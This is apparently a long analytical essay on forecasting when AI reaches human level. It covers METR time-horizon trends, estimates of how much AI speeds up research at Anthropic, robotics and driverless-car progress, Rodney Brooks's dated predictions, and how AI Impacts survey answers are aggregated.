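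Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's results gave horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, so a constant gap would delay the work-year milestone only to 2030. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Five months is a short period to judge from, but if the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening and METR's trend will be of little use for predicting when AI can do a year of real research.

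AI has also made less progress on judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI researcher needs judgment to choose which experiments are worth running, and a long time horizon on well-defined tasks may help least with that choice.

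Research agents can be valuable before they have good judgment, though. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

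### A measured speedup

Time horizons measure what AI can do in a test. In the fall of 2026, METR tried to find out how much AI was actually speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

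The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a chart that 新智元 (2026) reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口*. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

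Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's model improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

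A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

- Training computation and better algorithms both contribute to progress. If they contribute equally and computation stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for two to three times.
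- Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each, labor must speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, she thinks the necessary speedup might be about ten times.

Other estimates are lower. METR (2026) published a guess in July that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, estimated that speeding up work fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

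Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal polls, which fits Cotra's estimate. Tadepalli doubts that the speedup is that large. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computation^0.45. If AI made Anthropic's researchers even seven times as fast, losing AI would slow that progress as much as losing 91% of the company's computation for experiments. He suspects that few of its researchers would give up that much computation to keep AI.

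OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computation they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. This probably understates AI's contribution, because the question compared the newest AI with a model that could already write a lot of code, not with having no AI. The answers also come from a different company, but they still make it hard to accept a figure of 12 without question.

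Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR missed another cause, faster growth in the computation used for experiments. METR ruled out only faster growth in the computation used for training, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computation for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If so, the result fits fairly well with Erdil's view that AI helps but progress also depends on chips, since a company can't get more of them as quickly as it can copy software.

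### The forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate surprised even people with very short timelines. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had updated their forecasts in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for the "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep if it had to give up either the AI or all its software engineers. Their forecast dates assume that companies go as fast as they can.

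| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and use the same model, yet their 90% dates span 40 years. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the wait would exceed 44 years.

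The forecasters had stopped relying only on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred alternative was extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, a little later than his overall median.

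In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as normal. The 1.7 follows if AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speedup that large by then had less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, between 1.15 and 1.3 times.

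Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace all of a company's human researchers, to 2027, assuming that companies do not deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

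The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from selecting runs that match a result the model had given less than a 4% chance. Those runs use the model's most extreme settings, and the poor fit may mean that the model's structure is wrong rather than that those settings are right. Selecting them also treats the 1.7 figure as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3.

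How much METR's report should change a forecast depends on METR's reliability. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 and thought METR's report was five times as likely if the speedup was real as if it was not. They should then raise the probability to about 17%. They would need to think the report 24 times as likely to reach even odds. However, someone could reasonably decide that 4% had been too low in the first place, and Lifland and colleagues had other evidence. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

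### Whether other fields will follow

Even if the forecast for AI research is right, AI may not make similar progress in other fields, as Tadepalli argued. In Lifland and colleagues' model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field is one more research milestone, so faster research brings it closer. METR's assessment doesn't test that assumption, so someone who rejects the assumption could accept every number in the assessment and still expect AGI to take a long time.

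But that doesn't make a long wait likely. METR has also found exponential growth in time horizons outside software, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software is ten doublings behind. Ten doublings take three years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about six years if it doubles every seven months.

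A delay of decades requires the horizon in that field to grow much more slowly. If it doubled every two years, ten doublings would take 20 years. Such slow growth is most likely where success is hard to check, because AI companies train models largely on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI warns that the recent speedup may not extend to hard-to-check tasks. Forecasters would therefore learn more about long timelines by repeatedly measuring AI's work in such fields than by observing another year of rapid progress in software.

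## Robots, physical work and slow deployment

Physical work is one of the fields where AI could lag furthest behind its performance in software. Robots have to practice in real time, their mistakes can hurt people, and somebody has to build each one. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to equal the best experts at reasoning by 2030 and, without contradiction, expect HLMI, which covers physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, a decade or more later.

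### Moravec's paradox

Part of Erdil's long forecast for remote work rests on Moravec's paradox, which comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains very good at it. People do these things without effort, so they don't notice how much computation is involved. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People are bad at it, which is why it feels difficult and why a machine doesn't have to be very good to overtake them.

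The age of a skill is only a rough guide to its difficulty, though. Vision is far older than language, but neural networks learned to label photographs about a decade before they could write a decent essay. The supply of data may matter more. People had put billions of pictures and trillions of words online before anyone trained a large network on them, but hardly anyone had recorded what hands feel when they handle objects.

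The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If robots lag because evolution had a long head start, they may need much better algorithms or much more computation. If they lag because nobody has collected the data, the gap could close within years of somebody collecting it.

### Touch, data and falling robots

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, has worked on robots since the 1970s. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Some train their robots mainly on videos of people using their hands, and videos don't record touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University filmed a woman who took seven seconds to pick a match from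 a box and light it. With her fingertips anesthetized, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

Brooks also compares robots with the earlier successes of machine learning. Speech recognition worked because engineers had already learned, from decades of work on telephones, how to record sound and which parts of the signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

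This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Many researchers used to think that a machine couldn't handle language well without experiencing the world that words describe, and Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him too. Robots may also not need grippers that work like human hands. Brooks points out that suction grippers, which need little sense of touch, have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles.

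Even the data that companies do collect is scarce and crude. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, says that a person usually steers a robot through the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The operator feels almost nothing of what the robot touches. Holson guesses that the resulting precision is one to three centimeters, which is enough for folding towels but presumably not for buttoning a shirt. A group at MIT has tried a better method, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors and moves both hands together. This method captures touch data, but slowly. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* likewise expects the pace of progress in robotics to depend on the supply of high-quality training data.

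Reliability is a separate problem. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its grasps will fail ten times in a day of a thousand grasps, and a person has to deal with each failure. If a job takes fifty steps and all of them must go right, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has only about a 60% chance of finishing the job.

Walking robots are also dangerous to stand next to. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid balancing on two legs may fall on someone if its power is cut. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with about sixteen times the energy. Some companies have responded by making lighter robots. Brooks objects that these aren't strong enough to help an elderly person out of bed, one of the main jobs people want humanoids to do.

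Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Motors and arms must be strong enough to lift things, so they can't keep shrinking as transistors did. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks allows for perhaps a fourfold fall in price. Bank of America expects a smaller fall in the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid, from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). The Norwegian company 1X already rents out a household robot for $499 a month, or about $3 an hour if it worked 160 hours a month. At that price, how much useful work the robot can do matters more than its cost.

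### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks is testing his skepticism in public over an unusually long period. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. The predictions take three main forms. "BY 2021" means something will happen by that year, and "NET 2021" means it will happen no earlier than that year. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday.

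His January 2026 review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), concluded that the predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. In late July, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) graded seven more of them before their dates arrived and dropped the long tables from future reviews. Some predictions have two or three dates. Counting each date separately gives 53, of which he has graded 34:

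| Form of prediction | Graded by July 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier than a year | 24 | 12 |
| By a year | 8 | 2 |
| In a particular year | 1 | 0 |
| Not in his lifetime | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 34 | 19 |

His comments imply that about 29 of the 34 came out as he predicted. Three were too optimistic: a second American company launching people into orbit by 2022 (Boeing did it in 2024), more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, and a conversational agent with long-term memory in general use in 2025. He marked one date as too pessimistic in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023). The last is about driverless taxis, and its grade depends on what counts as driverless.

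A score of 29 out of 34 is less impressive than it sounds, because 24 of the predictions only say that something wouldn't happen before a certain year. Someone who assumed in 2018 that robots, cars and rockets would never do anything new would have got nearly all of those right. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. But many people at the time expected these things much sooner. Brooks lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgment none of those had come true.

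His grading is disputable in several places. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose pickup and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. For most purposes it is one, since the prediction would have badly misled someone who relied on it, such as a San Francisco taxi driver.

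He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. But language models are deep learning, and he describes them in his own scorecard as the same kind of network with many more layers. On a stricter reading, nothing has yet replaced deep learning, and the prediction that something would by 2027 is still open and likely to fail. He judged his prediction about the conversational agent more strictly, marking it as a failure because language models have no memory that they can update, although by then some chatbots could save notes from earlier conversations.

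These grades cover only a few of the 34, and the pattern in the errors is more informative for a long-range forecaster. Brooks was too pessimistic about taxis and did not foresee language models, but progress on robots that work with their hands in homes has been even slower than he expected. In 2018, he said that a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. By July 2026, he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks.

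Brooks's newest forecast, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He allows that robot hands may improve a lot by then. Because "pathetic" has no fixed meaning, people could easily disagree about whether he was right. Holson has suggested tasks that would make a better test, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In 2018, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available by 2040, so both forecasts can be right only if robot hands go from pathetic to dexterous in at most four years.

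Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more hopeful, giving a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. Brooks could be right as well, because such a robot might learn many simple tasks and still be clumsy.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Self-driving cars are the best evidence of how long capable robots take to become common. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week.

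In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over that many miles, but the result applies only to the places and conditions in which Waymo operates.

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On November 11, California barred its driverless cars from them after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already pulled back from freeways in May after other safety incidents.

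The cars also still depend on people. Remote staff respond to their requests for help, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help, though Brooks expects that rate to determine whether driverless taxis make money.

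LEAP asked its panel how much of the American ride-hailing market driverless cars would serve. The question, as worded in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, counts cars at "Level 4" or above, which need no human driver within a set area and set conditions. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the share was 0.27% at the end of 2024 and that the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 20%, compared with 12% for the public.

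Reaching 20% would take a 74-fold increase in six years, which means slightly more than doubling the share every year. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. To get from there to half a million in two years, rides have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. If driverless cars' share of all trips kept growing at that rate, it would reach roughly 9% by the end of 2030, below even the public's forecast. New cities could raise the growth rate, and another long suspension could lower it. LEAP counts Waymo's cars as driverless and Brooks doesn't, so the same fleet could make LEAP's forecast come true without making Brooks's wrong.

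### Humanoids at work

General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage than driverless cars. Industry leaders at Davos in January 2026 said that the core technical work for robots was largely complete, although they expected use in homes to require further advances, according to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026). A month earlier, Fortune (2025) found considerable doubt at a conference of humanoid builders. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company works on touch for robots, said that the field still had "a very, very big hill to climb".

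By late 2025, humanoid robots were doing real but narrow work, according to company data. Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of operation. Agility Robotics reported that its robots had moved 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia. A person moving one bin a minute would take about 1,700 hours to do that, less than a year of full-time work. Both jobs repeat the same few movements in a place the company has prepared.

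Unfamiliar settings are a better test of general ability. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published a paper on π0.5, a model it tested in homes that were not in the training data. Its robots could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, though they sometimes failed. The company also varied the number of places in the training data, and with about a hundred, the model did nearly as well in new rooms as a version that had trained in those rooms. This supports the view that data is a large part of the problem. But the chores were familiar from training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a robot would learn a trade.

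Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every company planning to put humanoids in customers' homes intended to have people operate them remotely, and that all the robots he had seen handle objects in live demonstrations were under remote control. Remote operation offers a direct test of Sanders's claim that existing robot bodies aren't good enough, because if a skilled operator can do a job through a robot, the robot lacks only the software to do it alone.

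Forecasts of humanoid robot sales differ enormously. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) predicted shipments of just over 40,000 in 2032. Less than a year later, Bank of America projected 90,000 for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030. Shipments may partly measure enthusiasm, since buyers include laboratories and companies that are only trying the robots out. Sales of ordinary industrial robots, which have proved useful for decades, have been flat at about 500,000 a year since 2021, according to Deloitte.

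### How fast can capable machines spread?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting them as separate processes. Adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and laws change. Electric motors are their main historical example. Factories gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and production lines around small motors and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

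Brooks reaches a similar conclusion in his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, twenty or more for a finished product to reach mass use, and more than fifty for a technology to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That warning is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question, which depends on how fast AI is spreading.

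Chatbots have spread much faster than Brooks's figures suggest. By October 2025, less than three years after its release, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that wide use can be shallow. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for so little time that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. LEAP's median expert expects 18% by 2030. That would be at least a fivefold increase in about six years, which is very fast compared with factory electrification. More than four-fifths of work hours would still involve no generative AI. Robots have spread far more slowly than chatbots because each one has to be built and delivered.

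The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could help with its own adoption, which earlier technologies such as the electric motor couldn't do. AI that matched skilled people at all remote work could plan a factory's new layout, write the software and train the staff. New companies that relied on AI from the start could also take business from slower ones, so adoption wouldn't have to wait for old companies to change. Humanoid robots might make much of the redesign unnecessary because they would fit into buildings and jobs meant for people. AI could then help design better robots and run the factories that make them.

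This reply seems right about planning and paperwork, which caused much of the past delay. It is weaker for steps that take time no matter how good the planning is, such as building a motor factory or driving enough miles to show that a car is safe. California's freeway ban came from a regulator's judgment about risk, and better AI would help mainly by giving regulators fewer reasons to intervene.

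If companies ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and the number doubles every year, they will ship 100 million a year by 2037, about as many as the cars and trucks the world now builds each year. Brooks considers SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket a remarkable case of a complex machine scaling up, and its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, humanoid shipments would reach 100 million a year around 2048. Both calculations assume that the robots are useful enough for people to want that many. If they become useful only in 2035, and sales stay low until then, both dates would be most of a decade later.

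Slow production of robots could also delay HLMI, even though HLMI needs only the first machine that can do each task, because working robots generate training data. A fleet of 90,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would gather 180 million hours of experience annually, far more than people could record by steering robots in laboratories. To collect data on that scale, companies must first sell robots that are only moderately useful. The data will be most valuable if the robots can sense touch.

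## Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasting HLMI requires weighing computing power, missing ideas, automated research and clumsy robots against one another, and there is no formula for this. Surveys collect the judgments of people who work on AI. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys since 1972 that asked when machines would reach roughly human level. The best known come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. In 2016 and 2022, it invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences to take part. In 2023, it invited researchers who had published at five conferences and in a journal.

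| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Inviting more people doesn't explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to authors from the original two.

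AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". LEAP's experts gave dates more recently, in spring 2026. Their answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but under an easier definition of AGI that leaves out robots.

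### How three answers become one year

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two forms of the question. Half say in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labor, FAOL). Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

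The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises toward 100%, giving that person's probability for every year. The analysts average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, so it isn't a typical researcher's answer.

Suppose only two people respond. Ann gives HLMI a 10% chance within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 33. Bob gives it 10% within 15 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 332. Both sets of answers fit a constant hazard rate, which produces one kind of gamma curve. Ann's probability of HLMI within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10), and Bob's is 1 − 2^(−t/100).

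Ann's probability of HLMI within 26 years is 83.5% and Bob's is 16.5%, which average 50%. The headline figure is therefore 26 years, although the midpoint between their medians is 55. If Bob changed his median from 100 years to 1,000, the headline figure would rise only to 49 years. The effect is so small because Ann is almost certain of HLMI by year 49, which alone brings the average close to 50%.

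Averaging also lengthens the late end of the forecast. Ann and Bob's combined curve reaches 80% only after 132 years. By then, Ann has been practically certain for decades and Bob has reached 60%.

Another option is to take the middle probability in each year instead of the average. With two people, this gives the same result. If Carol joins them with a constant hazard and a median of 60 years, averaging gives a median of 37 years, while taking the middle probability gives 60, the same as Carol's.

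Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried this on the 2023 survey. He considers the HLMI and FAOL questions two versions of one question, so he also merged their answers, giving them equal weight.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
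| Both, taking the middle probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's recalculated 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one.) The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. He has very low confidence that the middle probability is better than the average, and chose it mainly for convenience. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more weight. It combines probabilities of 0.1% and 10% into 1%, while an ordinary average gives about 5%. He couldn't use it here because in nearly every year many respondents' curves are almost exactly at 0% or 100%.

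The shape of the fitted curves matters much less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. In one bad case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when Adamczewski switched to curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

The respondents disagree widely, which a single curve cannot show. For full automation by 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Their answers about FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of 50% for those years would describe a view that few of them hold.

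### Answers that depend on the question

FAOL and HLMI are nearly the same event, yet the FAOL date was more than 60 years later in all three surveys in the table. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so differences between the groups can't explain the gap. In 2023, when respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

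Grace and colleagues also extrapolated from researchers' estimates of how far their own areas had come, as Hanson did. On this basis, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, though HLMI cannot arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

People who cite the survey rarely mention the later date, the one for FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also gave the FAOL date.

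Forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, the answers of those asked for years implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. For example, among respondents who gave probabilities for the full automation of retail sales, the median chance by 2043 was 50%. Among those who named the year with a 50% chance, only about 15% chose a year later than 2043.

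It isn't obvious which form is better. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may lead respondents to think these are the sensible periods to consider. Asking for the year with a 90% chance assumes that HLMI will almost certainly happen, which is awkward for anyone who doubts it. Combining the two forms gives a date between them, but there is no reason to think the true date lies there.

The move toward earlier dates in 2023 is more reliable than the dates themselves. AI Impacts used both forms of the question in 2022 and 2023. Even the form that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

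The definition of the target may matter little to the forecasts. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is easier than HLMI, which requires every task. But respondents gave it an even chance by 2060, while the 2016 respondents, whose answers were analyzed in the same way, gave HLMI an even chance by 2058. The simplest explanation is that many people answer as if asked about human-level AI in general and pay little attention to the details, though opinions could also have changed in the three years between the surveys.

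### Who answers, and whether they change their minds

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 authors. It first tested payment on about a thousand of them, then offered everyone $50 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the low response rate did not distort the results much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have decided whether to take part based on the questions, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. A larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, mostly about attitudes to AI, had a response rate of only 4%.

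One known bias makes the HLMI date slightly too late. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, their forecasts were 49% shorter than those of people with a first degree from North America.

Sarma and colleagues have the opposite worry, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. If optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, even a 100% response rate would not remove this bias.

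Surveys usually sample different people, so comparing them can't show whether individuals have changed their minds. Three years after the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 of its respondents. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to the same person's earlier answers. This group's 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, and with 49 people, a few large revisions could have produced it. The panel is too small to show that researchers were losing confidence, but it doesn't support the idea that their individual forecasts were stable either.

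### Checking the nearer milestones

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and some of those forecast dates have passed. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The 2016 forecasts below come from Grace and colleagues' first paper on the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). VentureBeat reported the 2023 forecast that AI would be able to prove publishable theorems in 22 years.

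| Task | Survey | 50% date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store worker | 2016 | About 2022 | No robot had done it by then |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2016 | About 2024 | Done by 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2016 | About 2024 | No robot had done it by then |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Done by 2023 |
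| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Done in 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | About 2045 | Done by 2026 |
| Solve a major open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | Done in 2026 |

The researchers underestimated progress on computer tasks and overestimated it on physical ones. The two late results are less certain than the early ones, because a task can be feasible even if nobody has done it, and few laboratories would spend a year and millions of dollars on a LEGO task.

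Some forecasts were closer. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents can do both as of 2026, so those forecasts were about right or slightly late.

The fairest rows for judging the forecasts are those whose dates have already passed, since errors could have appeared in either direction. The table has four such rows, and AI did two of the tasks early and two late. If a task is forecast for 2050, the only error that can be visible by 2026 is that AI did it early. If AI doesn't do it until 2080, nobody will know that the forecast was too optimistic until 2050 has passed. A count of all the rows therefore can't establish that researchers nearly always expect progress to be too slow.

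### The mathematics forecast

The most recent miss is also the largest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the December 2024 survey's median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven mathematical problems.

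On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, so someone who requires the machine to work entirely alone could dispute whether this fulfills the forecast.

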